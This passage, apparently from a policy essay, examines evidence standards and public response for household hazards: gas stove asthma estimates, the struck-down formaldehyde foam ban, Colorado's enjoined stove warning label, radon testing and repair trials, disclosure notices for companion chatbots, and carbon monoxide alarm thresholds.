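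The paper by Gruenwald and colleagues is very short and did not study any children. *The gas stove-childhood asthma kerfuffle*, a critique of the paper and its press coverage, points out that the paper applied an existing statistical association to figures on stove ownership. Gruenwald and colleagues nevertheless drew a causal conclusion, claiming to have shown that known measures "will lessen" the burden of asthma. Their calculation cannot show this because, as *The impact of modifiable risk factor reduction on childhood asthma development* explains, calculating an attributable fraction assumes that the risk factor causes the disease. They state two further assumptions themselves, that gas cooking is unrelated to other risks, such as tobacco smoke, and that some measure could reduce exposed children's risk to that of other children without changing anything else.

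The assumption about other risks matters because, if parents who cook on gas are also more likely to smoke or to live beside a busy road, the formula will attribute some of the harm from cigarettes or traffic to the stove. At least one of the authors worked on carbon-free buildings at RMI, a clean-energy organisation, but the authors' motives are a smaller worry because the inputs are public and anyone can check the arithmetic.

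The estimate depends heavily on the relative risk of 1.34, which combines seven European studies with three from North America. The North American studies alone gave 1.36, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 2.43, which is consistent with either a large harm or none. A larger 2024 meta-analysis by Puzzolo and colleagues put the increase in risk at only 9 per cent. The table shows what each value would mean if about 43 per cent of children are exposed, the proportion implied by the 12.7 per cent figure. It also assumes that roughly 6 million American children have asthma, based on the paper's statement that one in 12 does.

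| Relative risk | Source of the value | Share of childhood asthma | Number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | North American studies, lower limit | Below zero: stoves would seem to prevent asthma | – |
| 1.09 | Puzzolo and colleagues | 3.7% | About 230,000 |
| 1.34 | European and North American studies together | 12.7% | About 770,000 |
| 2.43 | North American studies, upper limit | 38% | About 2.3 million |

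### What else ties stoves to illness

Researchers at Stanford University measured what stoves emit, modelled how much nitrogen dioxide people breathe, and applied risk estimates for nitrogen dioxide. Kashtan and colleagues, in *Integrating indoor and outdoor nitrogen dioxide exposures in US homes*, found that stoves account for roughly a quarter of long-term exposure in homes that cook with gas or propane, and for about half or more in the 5 per cent of homes that burn the most gas. Stoves also account for nearly all the short peaks above WHO's one-hour guideline. Some homes are worse than average. *Effectiveness of HEPA/Carbon Filter Air Purifier in Reducing Indoor NO2 and PM2.5* cites measurements from homes in Baltimore, where the 24-hour nitrogen dioxide level exceeded 53 parts per billion, the EPA's annual outdoor limit, on 37 per cent of the days sampled.

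An earlier study by the group, from 2024, used measurements from more than 100 homes to estimate the harm. It found that gas and propane stoves may contribute to as many as 19,000 adult deaths a year in the United States and account for about 200,000 current cases of childhood asthma, as KUNC's *How a Colorado court decision could set back a push* (2026) reports. The asthma figure is close to what a relative risk of 1.09 implies, and about a quarter of what the 2022 paper implies. People have cited both asthma figures in public debate as if they supported each other.

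The method multiplies the ordinary rate of an illness by the number of people exposed and by the fraction 1 − e^(−βΔc), where Δc is the nitrogen dioxide that the stove adds and β is the risk per unit. When Δc is small, the fraction is nearly proportional to it. L. A. Cox, a risk analyst, objected that the study had not shown causation, that the relative risks were not statistically significant, and that nobody had justified the assumed relation between dose and illness. Nadeau, Kashtan and colleagues (2024) answered each objection in *Letter to the editor regarding “Challenging unverified assumptions in causal claims”*.

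They argued that epidemiologists judge causation by weighing several kinds of evidence together, following criteria that Austin Bradford Hill set out in the 1960s. In laboratory experiments, people with asthma reacted badly to breathing nitrogen dioxide for short periods. The gas also kills lung cells in a dish and gives mice asthma-like symptoms. Population studies find more childhood asthma where levels of the gas are higher, both outdoors and indoors.

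Cox relied on the convention that a result counts only if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. In Puzzolo's meta-analysis, the combined result for stoves and asthma just missed that cutoff, at 7 per cent. Nadeau and colleagues replied that the cutoff is arbitrary and that the result for high-income countries met it, at 4 per cent. Puzzolo's meta-analysis found stronger evidence for pneumonia and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease than for asthma. Nadeau and colleagues had modelled the dose relation as a straight line, a curve that flattens at higher doses, and a curve with no effect below 2 parts per billion, and the totals barely changed.

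The reply on causation is the strongest of the three, at least for the lungs. Cox was asking each study to prove causation on its own, but no single study established the harm from smoking. The reply on significance is weaker. Nadeau and colleagues call a 9 per cent increase large, but an increase that small could easily come from a difference between gas and electric households that the studies failed to measure. They answer that nobody has identified such a difference, which is a fair challenge to Cox but does not rule one out.

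The estimate of up to 19,000 deaths should also carry less weight than the asthma figure, because their own citations support it less strongly. In 2016 the EPA judged that short-term exposure to nitrogen dioxide causes respiratory effects, mainly by making asthma worse, and that long-term exposure is likely to cause them, including new asthma in children. It found only suggestive evidence that exposure increases deaths from all causes.

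An experiment that took gas stoves out of homes and counted the illnesses would avoid many of these arguments. The closest evidence comes from Ecuador, where about a tenth of households switched to electric cooking under a government programme. According to Nadeau and colleagues, a study of 9.5 million hospital admissions over six years found that admissions for respiratory illness fell among people who joined the programme but not among those who kept using gas. This evidence is important because it tests the remedy and not just the exposure. But households chose whether to join, so those that switched may have differed in other ways. The Californian study of rural homes, *Characterizing household air pollutant concentrations associated with an electrification program*, compared pollutant levels in the air. These respond within hours of a change of stove, whereas a fall in new asthma cases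 would take years to show.

### The formaldehyde foam ban

The CPSC learned how much proof a court can demand when it banned urea-formaldehyde foam, a kind of home insulation. Installers mixed a resin, a foaming agent and compressed gas on site and pumped the foam into the walls, where it set. It was cheap, resisted fire and suited old houses that were hard to insulate in any other way. It also gave off formaldehyde, a colourless gas, most heavily in the first months.

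According to the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983), the consumer office of the Denver district attorney asked the commission in October 1976 for a safety standard for home insulation, including urea-formaldehyde foam. Between 1979 and 1981, commission staff investigated 350 homes whose occupants had complained of sore eyes and throats, coughing, nausea, headaches and dizziness. Many families had moved out, and a few people had gone to hospital. The commission also collected formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam, which averaged 0.08 parts per million over the nine years after installation, compared with 0.03 in 103 homes without it.

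Then an institute funded by the chemical industry found that formaldehyde gave rats nasal cancer. Of 240 rats that breathed an average of 14.3 parts per million for six hours a day, five days a week, 103 had nasal tumours after two years. A panel of 16 government scientists accepted the study and advised the commission to presume that the gas could cause cancer in people. The commission's staff used the rat data, the home measurements and a computer model called Global 79 to estimate the risk to someone who lived with the foam for nine years, 16 hours a day. They put the extra cancer risk at between zero and 51 in a million. The commission concluded that the foam posed an unreasonable risk of cancer and irritation, and that no product standard would be adequate. On 2 April 1982 it banned the foam in homes and schools.

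The foam industry sued, and a year later three judges of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, struck the ban down. The law required them to uphold it only if "substantial evidence" supported the commission's findings, meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. They rejected the cancer finding for two reasons:

- Of the 1,164 homes, 827 were homes where someone had complained. The model was supposed to estimate the risk in an average home, and the commission had never measured a random sample.
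- The model's only evidence on cancer was a single rat experiment at doses nearly 180 times the average level in the homes. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required", the judges wrote.

The industry had also cited 11 studies covering 10,000 workers exposed to formaldehyde, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. The judges did not accept that these studies showed formaldehyde does not cause cancer. If the true risk were 51 in a million, only about half an extra case would be expected among 10,000 workers.

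The commission had conceded that the ban needed both findings, so losing on cancer was enough to lose the case. The judges also rejected the irritation finding. They agreed that the complaints pointed to "a real problem", but said that complaints could not show how likely an average household was to suffer. A regulator has to multiply the severity of an injury by its likelihood and weigh the result against the cost of the rule to makers and buyers, and the commission had no figure for the likelihood. The commission had also used the wrong procedure, because Congress wanted hazards like this handled under a different law, which would have given the industry a formal hearing with cross-examination.

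The judges' point about the sample is hard to dispute, but their point about the rats is partly wrong. They wrote that 20 more or fewer tumours would have changed the predicted risk drastically. Twenty fewer would have lowered the share of rats with tumours from 43 to 35 per cent, and 20 more would have raised it to 51 per cent. If risk is proportional to dose, either change moves the estimate by about a quarter. The serious uncertainty came from projecting from 14.3 parts per million down to 0.08, and testing more rats at the same dose would not have reduced it.

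Canada had banned the same foam in December 1980 and has kept the ban. The Canadian government's own measurements, which the judges mention in a footnote, show how much the choice of homes matters. Foam-insulated homes whose owners had made inquiries averaged 0.054 parts per million, foam-insulated homes chosen at random 0.040, and homes without foam 0.034. The foam therefore seemed to add 0.020 in the homes whose owners had inquired and only 0.006 in the random ones, while the American figures implied that it added 0.05. If it added only 0.006, the upper estimate of 51 cancers in a million would fall to about 6. That is probably too low for a newly insulated house because, as the commission objected, the Canadian survey did not account for the foam's age.

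The same evidence led to a lasting ban in one country and a failed one in the other, mainly because American law lets manufacturers make an agency prove its case in detail. In 2004 WHO's cancer research agency classified formaldehyde as a cause of cancer in people. This confirmed what the government panel had presumed about the gas, but it does not show that the foam in an average home was dangerous.

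### Colorado's stove label

In Colorado, a warning label needed more evidence than a ban, even though a ban takes a product away from people who want it. A law that the governor signed in 2025 required shops to put a yellow label on gas stoves telling buyers to "understand the air quality implications" of having one indoors. A code on the label led to a state health department page, which said that breathing pollution linked to gas stoves can raise the risk of heart disease, lung conditions and some cancers. Violations could cost up to $20,000 each, according to KUNC's *Federal judge blocks Colorado law requiring that consumers be warned* (2025).

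The Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers sued in August 2025, as the law was due to take effect, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. The association relied on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. But under Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case, judges only lightly review rules that require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. In 2018 the Court stressed that the information must be uncontroversial as well as factual.

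On 19 December 2025 Judge S. Kato Crews issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the state from enforcing the law while the case continues. The Climate Litigation Database's *Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers v. Weiser* (2025) summarises his reasoning. He rejected the argument that the label was the government's own speech and treated it as commercial speech by the shops. He found the label "objectively controversial" because scientific sources disagreed strongly about the health claims on the department's page, so the Zauderer exception did not apply. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which requires a state to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

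Colorado failed both parts. Crews wrote that the attorney general did not present "any conclusive evidence" on the health effects of gas stoves, and so had not identified a concrete problem to solve. He also held that the label was not the "least restrictive means" of informing buyers, according to the Denver Gazette's *Federal court issues injunction on Colorado gas stove labels law*. That is, the state could have told buyers about the risks in a way that interfered less with what shops say.

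The manufacturers hired an epidemiologist, Stacey Benson, who wrote a 54-page review concluding that current studies do not clearly show that gas stoves cause cancer, heart problems or asthma. Physicians for Social Responsibility, which joined the case to defend the law, hired one expert on the pollutants that stoves produce and another on the illnesses tied to them. KUNC reported that Crews thought the claims on the state's page "appear to be the minority view at best".

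Rob Jackson of Stanford told KUNC that this was not his view of the research. He found it frustrating that courts wait for scientists to confirm that pollutants known to be dangerous outdoors are also dangerous indoors. He argued for a precautionary principle, under which buyers would see the evidence and decide for themselves. The American Medical Association, the American Public Health Association and the American Lung Association have adopted resolutions saying that gas stoves create harmful indoor pollution. The lung association acknowledges that some studies find no significant link with asthma.

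Crews's finding of disagreement is fair for only some of the state's claims. No major health authority doubts that stoves produce nitrogen dioxide or that it irritates the lungs of people with asthma. It is less certain that stoves give healthy children asthma, and the claims about heart disease and cancer are less certain still. Colorado put all of these claims on one page, so doubts about the weaker ones undermined the rest.

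Alan Chen, a law professor at the University of Denver, makes a broader objection in The Colorado Sun. He argues that if a dispute is enough to defeat a warning, any company can hire an expert to dispute one, including warnings on medicines and food. Crews did ask whether the controversy was objective, so a company's say-so is not enough under his ruling. But the test still gives companies a reason to pay experts to raise doubts. Cigarette warnings survive because the harms of smoking are no longer in doubt. In a ruling published by FindLaw, Fifth Circuit judges found the federal government's new cigarette warnings factual and uncontroversial and applied the lenient test.

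The Climate Litigation Database listed no appeal or later ruling in the Colorado case as of October 2026. The manufacturers want a permanent injunction, and a lawyer at the Public Health Law Center told KUNC that they will almost certainly get one. On similar grounds, a federal judge in New Mexico has temporarily blocked a label for products made with PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, according to Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment*.

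### Two standards of proof

| | Formaldehyde foam ban, 1983 | Colorado stove label, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal question | Did substantial evidence show an unreasonable risk? | Was the message factual and uncontroversial, and if not, did the state have a compelling reason to require it? |
| Effect of scientific disagreement | The agency can still win if its own evidence is adequate | Disagreement triggers the strictest test |
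| What the judges found missing | A random sample of homes; more than one experiment on cancer; the likelihood of irritation | Conclusive evidence of harm; a narrower way to inform buyers |
| Stage | Final decision | Preliminary, pending a full hearing |

On paper the ban faced the easier test, because a reasonable person can accept evidence as adequate without thinking it conclusive. The Fifth Circuit found neither side's evidence on cancer conclusive, but it struck down the ban because the commission's data could not support its precise estimate of the risk. In Colorado the manufacturers needed only to show a real dispute, and the state then had to settle it in its own favor. The tests differ because the consumer safety law protects businesses from careless rules, while the First Amendment protects them from having to repeat contested statements. Even so, it is odd that warning people about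 an uncertain risk is harder than removing the product that causes it.

Radon advice has never faced either test. The EPA publishes its estimates in its own name and asks nobody to repeat them, so no company has grounds to object. Colorado can likewise keep its web page on gas stoves, because the injunction only stops the state from making shops direct customers to it.

### Why small, common and delayed effects fall short

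Suppose 8 per cent of children in homes without gas stoves have asthma, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result if gas stoves raise that rate. For a relative risk of 1.34, they would need about 1,800 children in each of two groups, one with gas stoves and one without, according to standard formulas. For a relative risk of 1.09, they would need about 23,000 in each. Halving the difference between the groups roughly quadruples the number of children needed.

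An effect on deaths is even harder to detect. About 3 million Americans die each year, and about 38 per cent of the population uses gas stoves. If stoves contributed to 19,000 deaths a year, they would raise the death rate in those homes by about 1.7 per cent. About one adult in a hundred dies each year, so a study would have to follow more than five million adults in each group for a year to detect that increase.

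Even a very large study could mistake a small difference in smoking for an effect of gas stoves. Smokers die at about three times the rate of non-smokers of the same age. If 13 per cent of adults in gas homes smoked and 12 per cent in electric homes, that difference would raise the death rate by about 1.6 per cent, almost exactly the effect the researchers were looking for. They would have to measure smoking, income, traffic pollution and diet very accurately before anyone could be sure that the stoves caused the extra deaths. This kind of research can seldom give a judge conclusive evidence, even if the 19,000 deaths are real.

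Radon's harm is hard to measure partly because every home contains some of the gas, so researchers can compare only people who breathed more with people who breathed less. They also have to estimate decades of exposure in houses that people may have left long ago. Radon takes decades to cause cancer, so if a regulator waits for cases to appear in a new population, people will already have been breathing the gas for a generation.

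Radon avoids this problem mainly because of studies of miners, whose exposures were high enough to show a clear effect in humans. Studies in homes then confirmed the effect near the levels that matter. In 1982, the evidence on formaldehyde came from rats exposed to 14 parts per million and from studies of workers that were too small to help. Nitrogen dioxide has been tested on people in laboratories and studied outdoors for decades, but the home studies directly relevant to stoves are small and have conflicting results.

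A regulator can still avoid some of the weaknesses that defeated the foam ban and the stove label. Measuring pollutants in a random sample of homes is quicker and cheaper than studying illness, and the Fifth Circuit faulted the CPSC for not doing it. When the commission closed its inquiry into gas stoves in 2025, it gave up its best chance of collecting such data nationally. A state that wants a label could also limit it to facts that nobody seriously disputes, such as that the burner gives off nitrogen dioxide, which can make asthma worse, and that a hood venting outdoors removes some of it. Manufacturers might sue over that label too, but they would find it much harder to show that its claims are controversial.

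## Whether households act on warnings and tests

Officials who rely on informing households need each one to complete a long series of steps. For radon, someone has to hear about the gas, buy a test kit, put it in the right place, post it to a laboratory, understand the result, pay for a repair and test again. In *An Evaluation of Strategies for Promoting Effective Radon Mitigation*, written for the EPA, Doyle, McClelland and colleagues (1990) point out that if half the people drop out at each of five steps, only 3 per cent finish. Even if 85 per cent get through each step, fewer than half finish all five.

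### Hearing about the risk

New Jersey officials worried in the mid-1980s that news of radon would cause panic. Experts estimated that about 30 per cent of houses in the north of the state had radon above the action level. For *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon*, Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz (1987) surveyed 800 residents across the state and a smaller group already in touch with the issue. They found that the most common response was apathy.

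There are several likely reasons. Radon is natural, so people have no culprit to be angry with. Most people have lived in their homes for years without any harm that they know of, and nobody can point to a neighbour who died from radon. Word of mouth didn't help much either. Some New Jersey residents who had found radon told interviewers that their neighbours avoided the subject or got angry, often because they feared for the value of their own houses.

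Telling people that they are personally at risk from radon may not lead them to test for it. *Perceived susceptibility and self-protective behavior* (Weinstein, Sandman and Roberts, 1991) describes a field experiment with 647 people, in which the experimental group got a telephone call and then a personal letter telling them that they lived in a high-risk area. Afterwards they were more likely than the comparison group to accept that their own homes might have high radon, but they did not order more test kits and were no more likely to intend to test. Across the whole sample, people who felt more at risk did order more kits, but the experiment suggests that this correlation is a poor guide to what a warning will do.

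### From good intentions to a test kit

*Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues, 1998) describes a later experiment in Columbus, Ohio, that showed what the telephone calls had lacked. The experiment tested the idea that people go through stages before they protect themselves, and that each stage has its own obstacle. Someone who is undecided may need convincing that the risk is real, while someone who has decided to test may only need to know which kit to buy and where to get it.

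Researchers recruited 1,897 homeowners who had not yet tested for radon. Everyone watched a six-minute introduction to radon and then said whether they had decided to test. About 71 per cent had, and the rest were undecided. The researchers then randomly assigned people to receive nothing more, a video about high radon levels in local homes, a video on how to choose and use a kit with an order form for $7 kits, or both. They phoned nine or ten weeks later to ask who had ordered a test.

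| What people received | Undecided people who ordered a test | People who had decided to test and ordered one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.1% | 8.0% |
| Video about the local risk | 3.5% | 10.4% |
| How-to video and order form | 10.1% | 32.5% |
| Both | 18.7% | 35.8% |

Of the people who said they had decided to test and got no further help, 8 per cent had ordered a kit two months later. Giving people at this stage an order form and instructions quadrupled that rate, while showing them a risk video made no significant difference. The video did help undecided people, 42 per cent of whom moved at least one stage closer to testing, compared with 19 per cent of those who got nothing. But hardly any of the undecided people who saw it went on to order a kit.

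The two obstacles combine almost exactly as the theory predicts. Among people who received both videos, 54.5 per cent of the undecided moved forward, and 35.8 per cent of those who had already decided ordered a test. Multiplying the two gives 19.5 per cent, close to the 18.7 per cent of undecided people who ordered one.

These conditions were favourable for testing because the participants had agreed to watch videos about radon, 77 per cent were college graduates, and they lived in a city where at least 64 per cent of homes were above the action level. Even so, about two thirds of the most willing group did not order a test. Many also discounted what they heard. After learning that 73 per cent of local homes had high radon, viewers estimated their own chance of having high radon at 54 per cent on average.

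In March 2023, Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency tested a much cheaper approach. It worked with behavioural researchers to improve the letter it was already sending to offer free tests to people in high-radon areas. They chose 3,500 households at random. A quarter got the existing letter. Another quarter got a version a fifth shorter, which told them that the agency had "reserved" a kit for them, that one in five homes in such areas had high radon, and that they should reply by a certain date. The other half got the new letter in an envelope printed with an imitation sticky note, and half of these households also got a radon map of their county.

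Of the households that received the existing letter, 21.9 per cent asked for a kit, compared with 32.6 per cent of those that received the new letter. The figure was 29.9 per cent with the special envelope, which seemed to add nothing, and only 25.7 per cent with the map. People who got the map tended to reply sooner, but fewer replied overall, perhaps because those who put off reading it never went back to it. The new letter changed several things at once, so the trial can't show whether the deadline, the "reserved" kit or the shorter text caused the increase. The trial followed households only until they asked for a kit, so it did not measure how many used it or fixed their homes.

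### From a high reading to a repair

Even people who know their homes have tested high for radon may not repair them. In *Promoting Remedial Response to the Risk of Radon*, Weinstein, Klotz and Sandman (1989) surveyed 141 New Jersey residents whose first tests had been above the action level and who had then asked the state for a free second test. They were unusually interested in radon. Many kept newspaper cuttings about it, and on average they answered 85 per cent of the questions in a radon quiz correctly. Yet only 19 per cent had started or finished a repair, while 43 per cent planned one, 27 per cent were undecided and 11 per cent had decided against it.

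Knowing more about radon did not make people more likely to act, and people whose homes had ten times the action level were no more likely to plan a repair than people just above it. About 35 per cent had first-floor levels that, by the EPA's figures, posed a greater risk of lung cancer than smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, but only 13 per cent thought their risk was that high.

Their main difficulty was practical. About half of those who had not settled on a repair said they did not know which method was best. Some of the 16 people interviewed at home wanted to know what someone with a similar reading had installed, what it cost and how well it worked. Time and better advice seem to have helped. When researchers contacted 123 of the group again in 1988, most had done something about their radon.

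A television campaign in Washington, D.C., at the start of that year reached many more people but had worse results. The station WJLA ran a series of reports on radon, and 125 supermarkets sold about 100,000 test kits at half price, $4.75. Doyle and colleagues then sent a questionnaire to 920 households that had returned kits, deliberately including many with high readings, and 77 per cent replied. They used the answers to estimate how many homes above the action level completed each step.

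| Step | Homes above the action level | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Single-family homes in the area | 381,714 | – |
| Bought a kit | 24,811 | 6.5% |
| Returned it to the laboratory | 13,845 | 55.8% |
| Said they had reduced their radon | 2,043 | 14.8% |
| Had spent money and could name the method | 1,093 | 53.5% |
| Tested again afterwards | 376 | 34.4% |

The campaign therefore led to a confirmed repair in about one in a thousand of the homes that needed one. The estimate of how many homes needed repair is probably too high, since it assumes that radon is as common in other homes as in those whose owners chose to test. But this does not affect the figures for the steps after testing, where most people also dropped out.

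Some of the official advice made it easy to do nothing. The EPA had given households with readings between 4 and 20 picocuries a few years to act, and only 12 per cent of them claimed to have done anything by the time of the survey, typically nine months after testing. Among households above 50 picocuries, 53 per cent did. Doyle and colleagues also suspected that the EPA's booklets had encouraged people to open windows or seal a few cracks, which rarely reduces radon enough. Some people also forgot their results. A quarter of those who had used a single kit could not state their reading, and none of the 21 who remembered it as at least 25 picocuries too low had made a credible repair.

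In this campaign, more households dropped out before testing than after it. If all 381,714 households had tested and then made credible repairs at the same rate as those who did test, about 30,000 would have made them. If every household that tested had made a credible repair, there would have been fewer than 14,000. The 30,000 estimate is optimistic, because people who have to be pushed into testing are probably less likely to pay for a repair.

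A trial in Kentucky tried to remove obstacles both to testing and to acting on the results. In *FRESH*, Hahn, Wiggins and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 515 homeowners to two groups. Half got free kits in person for radon and tobacco smoke. Staff later phoned them with the results and spent 20 to 25 minutes helping them decide what to do, and those with high radon got a $600 voucher towards a repair. The others could ask for free kits, which is closer to what health departments normally offer.

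Handing out the kits greatly increased testing. In the first group, 85 per cent tested, against 37 per cent of those who had to ask for a kit. But of the 59 homeowners in the first group with high readings, only 10 (17 per cent) said they had made a repair by the end of the study, 8 of them using the voucher. In the control group, 6 of 33 (18 per cent) did. That comparison is a little unfair to the programme, because the control households with high readings had asked for a kit and were probably more motivated. Among all homeowners, 10 of 257 in the first group and 6 of 258 in the control group reported repairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People in the first group said they were readier to act than the control group did at three and nine months, but this difference had disappeared by fifteen months.

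The Kentucky result suggests that the new Irish letter would lead to only a few more repairs than the old one. Suppose 1,000 households receive the new letter, everyone who asks for a kit uses it, one in five of them finds high radon, and 17 per cent of those make repairs. About 11 homes would then be repaired, compared with about 7 with the old letter.

The Kentucky result also casts doubt on the 85 per cent repair rate that Krop and colleagues assume. At a repair rate of 17 per cent, on a calculation from their published totals, testing two million homes would still return about $5.60 for each dollar spent, because a household that makes no repairs adds only the price of the test. But it would prevent about 1,000 deaths instead of 5,113.

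### Testing when a house changes hands

Doyle and colleagues found much better results among recent home buyers. They telephoned 303 buyers in Boulder County, Colorado, where there had been no intensive radon campaign and the state had no radon law. In 135 of the homes (45 per cent), someone had tested for radon before the sale closed. Of the 28 homes with high readings, 15 (54 per cent) had repairs, compared with 12 per cent of homes in the same range in Washington. Thirteen of the 15 were tested again afterwards.

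The computer company IBM accounted for some of this. It bought back the houses of employees it transferred elsewhere, but only if they had tested for radon and brought it below the action level. All six IBM employees with high readings had repairs made. Excluding IBM employees, buyers still had 41 per cent of homes tested and 9 of 22 high readings fixed. Estate agents also influenced testing. Among other buyers whose agents told them about radon, 68 per cent had a test, compared with 28 per cent of those who heard nothing from an agent or IBM.

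Only 2 of the 154 buyers whose homes had been tested said they had negotiated a discount because of radon, although a common worry is that buyers will accept a lower price and move in without reducing the radon. But the sample is small, and people who refused the full interview were less likely to have tested (27 per cent). Testing at sale is also slow, since about 5 per cent of homes change hands each year and reaching half of them could take 14 years. It does little for tenants whose landlords never sell.

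Montgomery County, Maryland, made radon tests compulsory for home sales under a law passed in November 2015 that took effect in October 2016. According to the American Lung Association's *Radon Testing and Home Sales*, laboratories recorded an average of 87 more tests a month in the year after the law took effect than in the year before it passed. Estate agents elsewhere had feared that such a rule would put buyers off, but sales rose by 72 homes a month and the median price rose by $18,000. A University of Iowa statistician found that both increases followed the existing trend.

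The association campaigns for more testing and the EPA helped to pay for the study, but the sales figures came from the local association of estate agents, which had no reason to make the law look effective. The study did not count repairs. There were about 1,000 extra tests a year. If the county were typical of the country, those tests would find about 70 homes above the action level. If buyers and sellers there behaved as they did in Boulder, about 40 of those homes would be repaired.

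### How many American homes have protection

House sales, including moves for work, prompt at least 85 per cent of radon testing and repairs in the United States, according to an EPA estimate cited in the EPA Office of Inspector General's *More Action Needed to Protect Public from Indoor Radon Risks* (2008). The inspector general found that in 2005 about 2.1 million of the country's 76.1 million single-family homes, or 2.8 per cent, had radon-reducing features. An estimated 5.1 million had radon above the action level. The two groups overlap only partly, because many new homes get a radon pipe without anyone knowing whether they need one.

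Of 6.7 million detached houses built between 2001 and 2005, about 7 per cent had radon-resistant features, and even in the areas with the highest predicted radon only 18 per cent did. If one new house in 15 exceeded the action level, builders added nearly 450,000 such homes in those five years. The EPA told the inspector general that it did not think Congress's goal of reducing indoor radon to outdoor levels was achievable.

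Later figures show progress but give no current total. According to White House performance figures, 107,000 homes gained radon-reducing features in 1996 and 219,000 in 2006. The EPA later reported that 2013 and 2014 had the country's highest recorded rates of repair and radon-resistant building. But it estimates repairs from sales of radon fans, some of which presumably replace old ones. Its 2026 report on the state grants describes hundreds of tests in schools and homes but gives no national count of repairs. In Delaware, for instance, the EPA reports more than 1,300 homes tested, just over 200 of them because of a sale. That share is far below 85 per cent, perhaps because buyers mostly hire private inspectors, whose tests a state programme may not count.

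The national targets have been more ambitious. In 2015, a coalition led by the American Lung Association aimed to have 5 million homes repaired by 2020 and to save 3,200 lives a year. The association's *Reflections on the National Radon Action Plan's Progress 2015-2020* (2020) reports that new rules on federal mortgage insurance for blocks of flats helped save 1,800 to 2,000 lives a year. Those rules require testing and repairs, so the coalition's proudest result came from a requirement rather than advice. The coalition then set a goal of 8 million buildings by 2025.

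A county can also appear to have low radon because few tests have been done there. AARST, which represents radon testers and repairers, notes that 13 per cent of American counties had no result above the action level between 2008 and 2017. Of those counties, 85 per cent reported fewer than ten tests in that decade.

### Telling people that a chatbot is a machine

The effect of the notices that New York and California require of companion apps seems to depend on whether users already know they are talking to a machine.

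*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) was a field experiment on more than 6,200 people who received sales calls. A chatbot that did not identify itself sold as much as experienced staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a machine, which was clearly news to the customers, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. These customers were curt and thought the caller less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

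People who open a companion app already know it is an AI, so a notice saying so may not stop them from getting attached. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) asked 98 people to chat online about either their feelings or plain facts. They told some that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, though it was always a person. Talking about feelings did people as much good, and brought them as close to their partner, when they believed they were talking to a chatbot as when they believed they were talking to a person.

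A label may do just as little to protect people from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost 95 per cent of the people who saw a label believed it, but it made no significant difference to how far they were persuaded. People who received the telephone calls about radon also accepted the information and carried on as before.

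None of these experiments followed people who had used an AI companion for months, so they cannot show how people respond after seeing a reminder many times. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026 that reminders could make things worse. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not a person and will not judge them, so a reminder may encourage them to confide more. Someone who is isolated and distressed may also find it painful to hear again that their confidant isn't real. The argument is plausible but needs a trial. An operator could run one fairly easily by showing reminders to a random half of its adult users for six months, then comparing the two halves' hours of use and mood.

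One advantage of California's reminder for children over New York's notice is that it gives the user something to do by suggesting a break.

### When information works

Information about radon led to repairs most often when there was a deadline, someone else had a stake in the result, and the next step was simple. A house sale creates a deadline because the buyer and seller have to settle the matter before closing. The EPA's advice to act "within a few years" set no firm deadline.

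The other party matters because most householders lose interest. IBM did not want to own houses with high radon, so its employees had a reason to follow through. But other people's interests can discourage testing. The inspector general heard that estate agents and sellers feared losing a sale, that builders wanted to keep costs down, and that home inspectors struggled to make money from a test that took at least two visits. A companion app's operator has a similar conflict of interest if it earns more when people use the app for longer, and would then be a poor choice to warn them about overuse.

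Households tend to complete simple steps. Doyle and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60 per cent of households had installed smoke detectors, which take an afternoon to fit, even where no law required them. The $7 order form in Columbus and the reply form in Ireland were also simple. Radon repairs are harder to arrange. The Kentucky homeowners got the kit, the result and some of the money, but they still had to find a contractor, agree a price and pay the rest, and they had no deadline from a house sale. A health department could make this easier by sending a high result with a local contractor's quote and a date for the work, which the household could accept by replying.

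## Whether alarms catch the harm

A carbon monoxide alarm requires much less of a household than a radon test. Someone has to buy it, put it near the bedrooms and replace it every few years, but otherwise the family only has to act when it sounds. Most American alarms follow UL 2034, a standard that the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 1992. The standard is voluntary for manufacturers, though some places that require alarms, including New York City, also require them to meet it.

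### When an alarm sounds and when it must stay silent

When a carbon monoxide alarm sounds depends on both the concentration of the gas and how long it has been present, because the danger depends on how much carbon monoxide has built up in the blood. The alarm therefore does not sound as soon as it senses the gas. *Carbon Monoxide Alarm Conformance Testing to UL 2034* (Brookman, 2013), a report by CPSC staff, lists the test points in parts per million (ppm).

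| Carbon monoxide in the air | What the alarm must do | Haemoglobin eventually bound to carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ppm | Sound after 4 to 15 minutes | 41% |
| 150 ppm | Sound after 10 to 50 minutes | 21% |
| 70 ppm | Sound after 60 to 240 minutes | 11% |
| 30 ppm | Stay silent for 30 days | 5% |

The last column is a rough calculation of where the blood level would settle if someone breathed that air for a day or so. It combines carbon monoxide's 245-fold stronger bond with the oxygen level deep in the lungs, about 14 per cent or 140,000 ppm:

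haemoglobin with carbon monoxide / haemoglobin with oxygen = 245 × ppm / 140,000

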